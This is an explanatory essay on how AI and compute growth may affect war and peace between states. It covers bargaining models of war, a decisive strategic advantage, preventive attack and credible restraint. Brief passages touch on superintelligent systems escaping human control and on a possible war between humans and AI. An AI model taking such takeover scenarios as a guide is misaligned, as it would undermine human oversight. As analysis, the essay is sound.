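# Whether peace can last as computing power and artificial intelligence grow

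## What is growing, and what peace means

Scholars of international relations have long asked how new technology and uneven growth change the risk of war. Companies and governments are now building up artificial intelligence (AI) and the computing power behind it very fast, and in recent years some scholars have asked whether this growth makes war between states, and disorder inside them, more or less likely. AI may change which states are strong, how well weapons survive an attack, how long leaders have to decide in a crisis, who can obtain dangerous capabilities, what countries gain from trade, and how well they can check each other's promises. Some of these changes could make conflict more likely, and others could make it less likely.

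### Peace, and how much of it there is

In the narrowest sense, peace means that no states are at war with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were at peace in that sense throughout the Cold War, although they aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other for much of it. Stable peace is a stronger condition. The economist Kenneth Boulding, who popularized the term in *Stable Peace* (1978), used it for a relationship in which war is so improbable that people leave it out of their plans. France and Germany have had this kind of peace for decades. Order within states means that governments and citizens settle their quarrels without civil war, coups or widespread political violence. A country can have one of these without the others.

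The world starts from a poor position. The *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026), the Institute for Economics & Peace's yearly ranking of 163 countries and territories, reports 61 active state-based conflicts in 2024, more than at any time since the Second World War. A conflict is state-based if a government is fighting on at least one side, and it enters the count once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year. A newer tally from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, *UCDP* (2026), reports 65 for 2025. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Both the 65 and the eight are the highest since the series began in 1946.

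The eight are a small share of the 65, but they include the war between Russia and Ukraine, which accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in the world that year. That percentage excludes massacres of civilians, which killed around 76,500 people in 2025. Uppsala University attributes much of the rise in such killings to Sudan, where the fighting is within one state. So peace between states can't substitute for peace within them, or the reverse.

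Average peacefulness has also fallen for twelve years running, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and 119 of the 163 countries are less peaceful than in 2008. Wars have also become harder to end. In the 1970s, 23 per cent of state-based conflicts ended in a peace agreement and 49 per cent in a clear victory. By the 2010s, those shares were about 4 and 9 per cent. AI can hardly explain most of this, since the decline in peacefulness began in 2014, years before capable general-purpose AI models were available. The institute's index is a baseline, and one more year of decline would be weak evidence about AI's effect on peace either way.

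The institute also treats weapons as a departure from peace, and automatically gives any country with nuclear arms the worst mark for heavy weapons. Someone who thinks nuclear arms prevented a war between the superpowers during the Cold War would count them in a country's favour. The index barely measures stable peace. Its closest measure is a score from one to five that country analysts assign for relations with neighbours.

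### Compute, and what it buys

Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI. Training uses data to adjust the very large set of numbers that makes up a model. Inference means running the model each time someone gives it a task. People measure compute in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. The paper also notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. AGI is only roughly defined, and there is no agreed test for it.

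Compute is worth watching because more of it has so far steadily produced better models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that the largest models now take more than ten billion times as much training compute as the largest of 2010. That is a doubling every five or six months, on average, for well over a decade. Since autumn 2024 compute has also mattered after training, because developers found that a trained model does much better on hard problems if it uses more computing time to reason before it answers.

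The buildings that hold the chips have grown too. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, ranked New Carlisle first in November 2026. Amazon owns the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the whole city of San Diego. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach roughly 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

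Electrical power understates the growth in computing, because chips improve. Epoch AI also measures sites in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. The record for a single site rose from about 100,000 of these in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. The record for electrical power doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running list of the institute's work. The computing record therefore grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year and the power record by about 2.3, so each watt supports roughly 40 per cent more computing every year.

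The growth is also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee that leads the world by that measure. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but it suggests why Chinese and American officials might see the same trend differently.

Compute is only an input, and what models can do with it is harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this by task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same set and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour for the best public model, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. That figure is old for such a fast-moving field, and the method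 has limits that matter more as models improve. A model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. The tasks have clear goals and clean scoring, which most human work lacks. Once a model passes nearly all the longest tasks in the set, its measured horizon is little more than a lower bound.

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines scores from many tests on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. A point therefore has meaning only relative to other models, and a general could not learn from a ten-point gain what new things a rival can do.

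Governments can see the data centres, at least roughly, but they know much less about what the models inside can do. Epoch AI reckons that about 80 per cent of its power estimates for data centres fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Rendall and colleagues similarly contrast AI with planes and missiles, which one side can count and the other side can check.

### Deterrence, stability and the security dilemma

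Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail, or to bring them more harm than gain. Strong border defences deter an invasion by making it seem likely to fail. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mostly on the threat of retaliation, since each could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker's cities. This only works if enough weapons survive the first attack, so both countries put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability.

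Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or feels forced to. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each. If a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's warheads, the remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker, so neither side has a reason to attack. If a surprise attack on the same arsenal would destroy 999, the attacker might escape serious retaliation. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire first, because it might lose everything by waiting, even if neither wanted a war.

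A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. In the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States went on to build hundreds of its own. It turned out that the United States had been ahead. Facing a much larger American force, Soviet leaders spent the 1960s building up theirs.

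The two countries never fought each other directly, but their peace was not stable. Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest parallel to the present, and they stress that building that order took decades of work, with harrowing close calls and a lot of luck.

### Two views of what AI does to peace

Rendall and colleagues hold a version of the view that AI upsets the balances that keep peace. They focus mainly on a race between the United States and China. They argue that automated warfare leaves less time to think in a crisis. Because AI is hard to measure, two states may disagree about who is stronger, and both may go to war expecting to win. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to act first. Mistaken fears could do much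 of the same damage, since a state that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may be quick to use force.

On the opposite view, AI supplies information, wealth and means of enforcement that peace has often lacked. AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Fast economic growth could ease scarcity and the tensions that come with it. Machine advice might be freer of the fear, anger and wishful thinking that lead governments to misjudge each other. AI might even let states make promises they could not later break. Rendall and colleagues also set out this case, before arguing against a race. One worry is that some of these benefits, unlike the dangers, depend on states already cooperating. AI can help monitor an arms control agreement, for example, only if states have agreed to one.

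### Why the experts disagree

For their February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior people in national security and some people who study economics and science. They thank eighteen by name, including a former secretary of the navy, former deputy national security advisers, leaders of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and OpenAI's own chief economist. The group comes from American institutions, the publisher sells AI, and the paper gives no count of how many people hold each view. The interviews are good evidence of how widely opinions vary, but they can't reliably show which views are most common.

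The interviewees' views varied widely. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, thought the military effect depends mostly on whether armed forces can absorb the technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, thought AI could by itself become "a central driver of strategic stability". He also described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. No one interviewed claimed to be able to predict the outcome.

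Pruet and colleagues trace much of this to unanswered technical questions, which they sort into three pathways: the use of force and its deterrence, the resources that make a nation powerful, and a state's ability to understand its rivals.

The main unknown about military force is how far AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, but the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by producing good predictions from wrong theories. A defence planner who believes Microsoft has to doubt every weapon with a long service life, including missile submarines, whose value depends on staying hidden, while a planner who believes Kapoor and Narayanan can keep to the existing schedule.

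A country with ten times the compute of its rival could end up slightly ahead or decisively ahead, depending on how AI capability grows with compute. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. If capability rises gently with compute, the weaker nation loses more by attacking than by waiting. If capability jumps at some threshold, attacking early may look like the better option, even if the two nations and their aims are the same. Pruet and colleagues also describe a middle possibility, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cyber operations.

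Their example of a jump concerns planning. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until several steps later. If a trap closes at the seventh step, a planner who can see six steps ahead walks into it and one who can see eight does not. A modest gain in foresight then gives one side a large advantage, and that side can start setting traps the other cannot detect.

Nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles within three years if AGI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. If training compute kept growing at its pace since 2010, reaching a run of that size would take about five years, and reaching one a million times larger than any so far would take about nine. A 400-fold disagreement about the requirement therefore shifts the date by only four years, provided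 the growth continues, which is uncertain. They make a similar point about the debate over timing, much of which is now between two years and ten. Both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

The pathway of understanding affects peace by changing what states can keep secret. A capable enough model might infer secrets from public material, such as a cabinet's likely deliberations or a trick of physics in a weapon design. People have done this without AI. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers published the same idea years later. Meanwhile, research inside a data centre may leave few traces that outsiders can see. A state could therefore find it harder both to keep its own secrets and to learn its rival's.

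Pruet and colleagues suspect that all this doubt has produced "a period of false stability", in which governments put off costly steps because nobody can tell them whether the steps are needed. They want the technical questions answered soon, to leave time to prepare. That seems right if capability grows gradually, but if a jump is close, the weaker side would also learn from the same research that its time to act is running out.

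## Why states fight when a deal would cost both less

A state that expects to fall behind a rival has a reason to attack but also a reason to bargain. War kills people and destroys property, so both states would do better to agree beforehand to whatever terms would end it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats governments' failure to reach such an agreement as the central puzzle about war and asks what causes it. His model separates the odds of winning, the losses from fighting and whether states can trust each other's promises, which makes it useful for asking what AI might change.

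### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose states A and B both want a good worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A and B cA and cB respectively, in the same units as the good. On average, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − cA. B prefers peace if its own share is above 1 − p − cB, which means A's share is below p + cB. So any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both.

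If p is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.15, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B. A will accept anything above 0.45, and B will let A have anything up to 0.75. The width of this range, 0.30, is the total cost of the war.

When one state grows stronger, the range of deals that both prefer to war shifts but stays just as wide. If p rises to 0.8, the range runs from 0.65 to 0.95, so B has to concede more, but both still prefer a deal. A lead in AI would therefore change the terms of peace without necessarily ending it. Fearon does assume that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival, and he names Hitler as a possible exception.

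### Secrets and bluffing

A and B may disagree about p. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A insists on at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.55, so no deal suits both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the total cost of war.

Fearon thinks such a gap between two governments' estimates needs explaining. Each government knows that the other has information it lacks, so the two could pool what they know and settle on one estimate. But each also wants good terms, which a weak state can get by pretending to be strong. A strong state may need to hide whatever would win it the war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how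 much its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them this, and revealing the war plan as proof would have lost Japan its advantage.

States can also misjudge a rival's willingness to fight. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6, but A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 0.05 or 0.20 of the disputed prize. If A demands 0.65 of the prize, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.80, B accepts only if its cost is 0.20, and otherwise fights. If war would cost A 0.15, the larger demand yields 0.625 on average, less than the certain 0.65, so A makes the smaller demand. If war would cost A only 0.05, the larger demand yields 0.675 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

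A state can't learn what war would cost its rival by asking, because the rival would claim a low cost whether or not it was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" and took little notice. A state can make its threat believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but that can bring war closer.

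### Promises that a stronger state would break

A deal can fail even if neither side has secrets. Suppose the good yields 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period decides who owns it in both. A would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 later, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole good in the first period, worth 1. In the second period A could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so B has no need to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, which is less than 1.3, so A fights.

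Both states would do better than war under a deal that gave A 0.7 in each period. A would get 1.4 in total and B would get 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But A knows that B will have no reason to hand over 0.7 in the second period, when 0.1 is enough to keep the peace. This is a commitment problem. If A's later chance of winning were 0.5, A would get 0.4 in the second period and 1.4 in total from peace, so peace would hold. The tipping point is 0.4, so peace survives a moderate decline in A's power but not a steep one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

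In this example A fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear that B will ever attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia had no way to commit itself to restraint. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

States also can't trust each other to keep a deal if striking first brings a large advantage. In the original example with costs of 0.15 for each side, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. A will hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare. Europe's powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Smaller advantages still narrow the range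 of deals both sides would accept and make bluffing more dangerous.

If AI did shift power as fast as in the two-period example, which is uncertain, promises would be hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why, using the case of a United States that is about to gain a huge lead in AI and promises not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty for breaking the promise might look heavy today but trivial once the country had overwhelming power. The leaders who made the promise might also change their minds or lose office.

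Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States will get it, or how it would behave. The two-period example supports this view. If A sees only an even chance that its odds of winning will fall to 0.2, and otherwise expects them to stay at 0.7, waiting can be worth up to 1.35 to A, more than the 1.3 it expects from war. Uncertainty about the future can therefore prevent war, although disagreement about present strength makes war more likely.

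### Goods that nobody can divide

Some goods seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, whose succession France and Prussia disputed before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon finds this a weaker explanation of war than secrets or commitment problems, because states can settle such disputes by paying each other, linking one dispute to another or even drawing lots.

Powell argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really another commitment problem. If A and B drew lots for the throne with a 60 per cent chance for A, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both would do better than in a war, but the loser could still go to war after the draw. A decisive strategic advantage in AI may also look indivisible, since two rivals can't both overpower everyone else. They could agree to share its benefits, but the losing state would have to trust the winner to keep the agreement.

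### Why AI strength is hard to judge

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about war between people and AI systems, but several of its reasons for thinking AI strength is hard to judge apply equally to states that use AI against each other. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There have been no wars between such systems to learn from. Engineers cannot work out a trained model's plans by examining its internal workings, and models can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of their training. Rendall and colleagues add that hackers might secretly have compromised a state's systems before a confrontation, and its leaders would then overrate their own strength.

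Two governments that find AI equally baffling might still settle on the same estimate of p, which would leave the full range of deals open. Goldstein answers this objection by saying that people and machines may reason very differently. That answer is weaker when both sides are human governments, so for states I would put more weight on secrecy.

Each government can test its own AI models at length but sees little of what its rival's models can do. Revealing a capability may also destroy it, since a rival that learns which software flaw an AI system has found can fix the flaw. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a related problem identified by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. Inspections open enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also expose its military secrets, so states sometimes prefer an arms race.

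AI could also bring the two sides' estimates closer together by helping analysts learn more about the other side's forces from satellite images and intercepted messages. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how the pace of AI development affects this. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when states know little about each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race could shorten that period, and that AGI could then improve prediction. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but a race gives each side reasons to hide its progress.

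AI analysis could also help rivals agree on who would win a war without either side giving away a secret. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chance of winning because a rival stood firm in a crisis. Rational leaders would do this often if secrets about military strength were the main source of disagreement. Leaders may therefore disagree mostly because war is complex and people reason about it badly. AI could reduce that kind of error, although nobody has shown that it would do so in a real dispute.

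Better knowledge does not always make peace more likely. In the late 1930s Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. According to Powell, Britain went to war after it became more confident that it could never satisfy him. Better intelligence can prevent wars that start from a misjudgement, but it can't make a rival's promises trustworthy.

### When fighting becomes cheaper

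Drones and other automated weapons may let a state fight while risking fewer of its own soldiers. If the cost of war falls from 0.15 to 0.05 on each side, the range of deals in the first example shrinks from 0.45–0.75 to 0.55–0.65. Both states still prefer a deal in that range to war, but a gap of just over 0.10 between their estimates of p is enough to rule one out, compared with just over 0.30 before. A low cost of war is therefore most dangerous when strength is hard to judge, and AI could both lower the cost and make strength harder to judge.

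If only A's cost falls to 0.05, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.75. A can then insist on a larger share, and B may have to concede it without a war. Fearon also measures costs relative to the value of the disputed good. If AI doubled that value while the destruction stayed the same, a cost of 0.15 would fall to 0.075.

The decision to go to war depends on the cost that leaders expect. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often believe a new technology will bring quick and easy victory, and that AI could encourage the same belief. Its examples include Germany's plan to defeat France rapidly in 1914 and American hopes for precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. The commentary covers only wars that happened, not cases where new weapons led to no attack, so it cannot show how often this mistake leads to war. It does show that a war can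 look almost riskless beforehand and then last for years. The war in Ukraine has also remained costly despite the use of drones.

Fearon notes that new weapons can make war less attractive to both sides if they raise the chance of total victory or total defeat and lower the chance of stalemate, because states care most about survival. If AI made it possible to destroy an army in days, each side might fear losing its own too much to risk war.

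### Where the model falls short

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of war, but leaders often bear only part of it. Suppose a war in the first example would save A's leader from losing office, and the leader values that at 0.4. War is then worth 0.85 to the leader, but B will concede only 0.75, so no deal is possible even though war is bad for A's people. If casualties are one of the main reasons citizens turn against a war, automation could make this problem worse by reducing them.

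Leaders also misjudge things for reasons that have little to do with secrets. They may believe their own propaganda about their soldiers' courage, or listen only to advisers who agree with them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do, so a false alarm could put a government in A's position in the two-period example.

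Even with good measurements, we could not use the model to predict which disputes will end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. On this view, AI could raise or lower the risk of war, but no one could tell whether it had caused or prevented a particular war.

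The basic model also leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell shows that a state may choose war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A state that spends a tenth of the disputed good's value on deterrence each year will have spent the good's full value after ten years. If keeping up in AI means buying new chips and data centres every year, a state could decide that a single war would cost less, even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is.

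## Fear of being overtaken, and attacking before it happens

A state has the most reason to attack a rising rival when it expects its own chances in a war to fall steeply and soon. Some writers think AI could cause such a fall within months by giving one country a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest take to mean a lead it could keep indefinitely. Both stress that nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. But a government that believed it was possible might still start a preventive war to stop its rival from becoming stronger.

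### How a lead of months could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from AI developers and commentators. It uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower the rest. A prominent example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

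The argument starts with research at AI companies. Once AI systems can do most of it, progress no longer depends on how many human experts a company can hire. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow this down, but AI might also help design faster chips and speed up their production. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage may already have begun, since AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The idea is therefore common among specialists, though they have never seen such a change and could easily be wrong.

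Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and each doubles the capability of its AI every year. A's AI is then always about 1.4 times as capable as B's. Now suppose research speeds up, so the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half. When A finishes its first doubling, its AI is still about 1.4 times as capable as B's. When A finishes its fourth, ten and a half months later, its AI is nearly five times as capable, even though B is on the same path and still only six months behind. If A then hits a physical limit, B will catch up six months later. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, and whether he is right depends largely on what A can do in those months.

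A would have to turn better AI into weapons and industry. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the doctrine expect cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of coordinated drones, new biological weapons, missile defences, and automated factories. The factories matter a great deal because A gains no military advantage from a weapon design until it builds the weapon in quantity. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He expects armed forces without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

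A could then make its lead permanent by using threats or an attack to force everyone else to stop developing AI. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States, once it was clear that it would win, would instead offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on their own AI. He worries that they might try to sabotage the American effort before then. They would also have to believe the promise, which is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell describe.

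All this takes for granted that people can control a superintelligent system. If they can't, no country gains the advantage.

### Why a lead might not win a war

Rendall and colleagues report an objection from Fearon and others that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. An AI system might design a missile in a week, but an army needs factories to make it, tests to show it works and soldiers who know how to use it. If that takes two years, B in the example above will have caught up long before A has any missiles. Automated factories could shorten the delay, although people would have to build the first of them at an ordinary pace.

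Spies might shorten A's lead too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American policy institute IAPS, judges that US projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress. A stolen model would still need chips to run on, so theft closes a gap in knowledge faster than a gap in compute. Less helpfully, good spying can also show a government that it is falling behind.

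The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a large lead in AI would rarely bring quick victory against a great power. His first reason is that a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can go north or south and the defender can guard only one route. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker will run into the defence half the time. To do better, the attacker has to find out where the defenders are, which takes sensors or spies as well as intelligence. Weisiger's main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which worked because the Allies misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had moved forces to the Ardennes sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. An AGI could have identified Germany's best plan, but that plan would still have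 risked failure.

AI also acts faster than people, and Weisiger accepts that fast drone swarms could overwhelm a local defence. In Ukraine, however, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Fighting between advanced armies destroys equipment so quickly that an army with the best AI would need a constant supply of replacements, and its factories would limit what it could do. Winning battles might not be enough either, since the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

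These arguments seem strong against a country that has AGI but must rely on today's factories. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner's full scenario, in which automated industry removes the supply problem. Weisiger says he can't judge how likely AGI is. He may also be too confident when he writes that an AGI would have no reliable way past an "air gap", a defence against cyberattack that keeps a computer disconnected from outside networks. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Still, that was one plant, and disarming a whole country would be a far bigger task.

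A lead in AI would probably matter much more against weaker states than against great powers. Weisiger expects the gap to widen between armies that use AI well and those that don't, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter a stronger army. Great powers do, which limits what a lead could achieve against them as long as enough of those weapons would survive an attack.

### Whether a rival would strike first

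In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) give three conditions for a preventive attack: leaders expect AGI to shift power a great deal, they see the rival as hostile, and they think force would achieve enough to justify the losses and risks.

Leaders may not expect a large shift. Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. Such doubts make an attack less likely, but they could disappear quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

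Using force to stop a rival's AI progress also looks unpromising. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI research has no milestone that everyone would recognise, comparable to producing enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

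After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find it more likely that a state would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Although a state with a monopoly has less to fear, it has a lot to lose. If its chance of winning a war is 0.9 while it alone has AGI and 0.5 once a rival has it too, it is the declining power in Fearon's sense. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, and it might have better means of attack than a state that was falling behind.

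*The Manhattan Trap* is much more pessimistic. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to build superintelligence because it would bring decisive military power should expect rivals to see the same thing and risk war to stop it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage.

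Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advising the American government considered what to do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they took options that might undermine stability between the two countries depended on how large and lasting they thought the first mover's advantage would be. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so we can't infer from it how often real leaders would choose such options, but it does suggest that officials with similar information could give very different advice.

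This creates a dilemma for people who brief politicians on AI. In issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world or mostly to avoid the subject. A leader who takes the technology seriously can prepare for it better, but is also more likely to see a reason to attack. Avoiding the subject seems a poor solution, because leaders may find out later anyway, when a rival's progress is alarming and they have had no time to think.

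### The strike on China that the United States did not carry out

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a nuclear-armed China, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest, but officials in Washington went on studying air strikes and sabotage.

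A 1964 State Department study argued against an attack, concluding that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks and that China might rebuild within a few years anyway. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Hostility was not enough to bring about an attack. The United States held back even though its troops had fought China's in Korea only a decade before and China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected China to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that the bomb contained uranium, so bombing the suspected plutonium site might have left the real source untouched.

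China and the United States could now retaliate against each other with nuclear weapons, so the case for holding back is stronger than it was in 1964. But Johnson's advisers were weighing the threat from a handful of crude bombs, and someone who accepted the dominance doctrine would think much more was at stake and might well decide differently. Governments also do not always hold back. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons.

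### How a leading state could promise restraint

Patell and Guest think the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by credibly promising not to "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. They say this would benefit the United States, because a war with another great power would be terrible even if the United States won. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of trying harder to be able to win a nuclear war.

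But an aggressive country would make the same promise. Patell and Guest set this out in a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an aggressive leading state would gain 10 by trampling its rival, and a non-aggressive one would gain nothing. The rival would lose 8 if trampled and 3 by fighting a preventive war. It doesn't know whether the leader is aggressive.

The leader might try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice worth 4. The rival would learn nothing from this, because an aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice and still be 6 ahead after trampling the rival. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise is more useful, but it would have to be at least 10 to stop an aggressive leader, since a penalty of 4 would also leave it 6 ahead. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish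 a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the country.

A weaker promise can be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure what will happen. With these numbers, the rival does better to attack only if it puts the chance of trampling above 37.5 per cent. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it in that case, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives about 51 per cent, so it attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 50 per cent, the total falls to 32 per cent and the rival waits, though it is still far from trusting the United States. If it had been certain of the first two points, the total would have been 50 per cent and it would have attacked despite the same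 reassurance.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose could start now. AI developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. The US government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tighten its rules on who may use unrestricted models, and give Congress more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, but a first strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Some of these measures could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States is close to having a new weapon.

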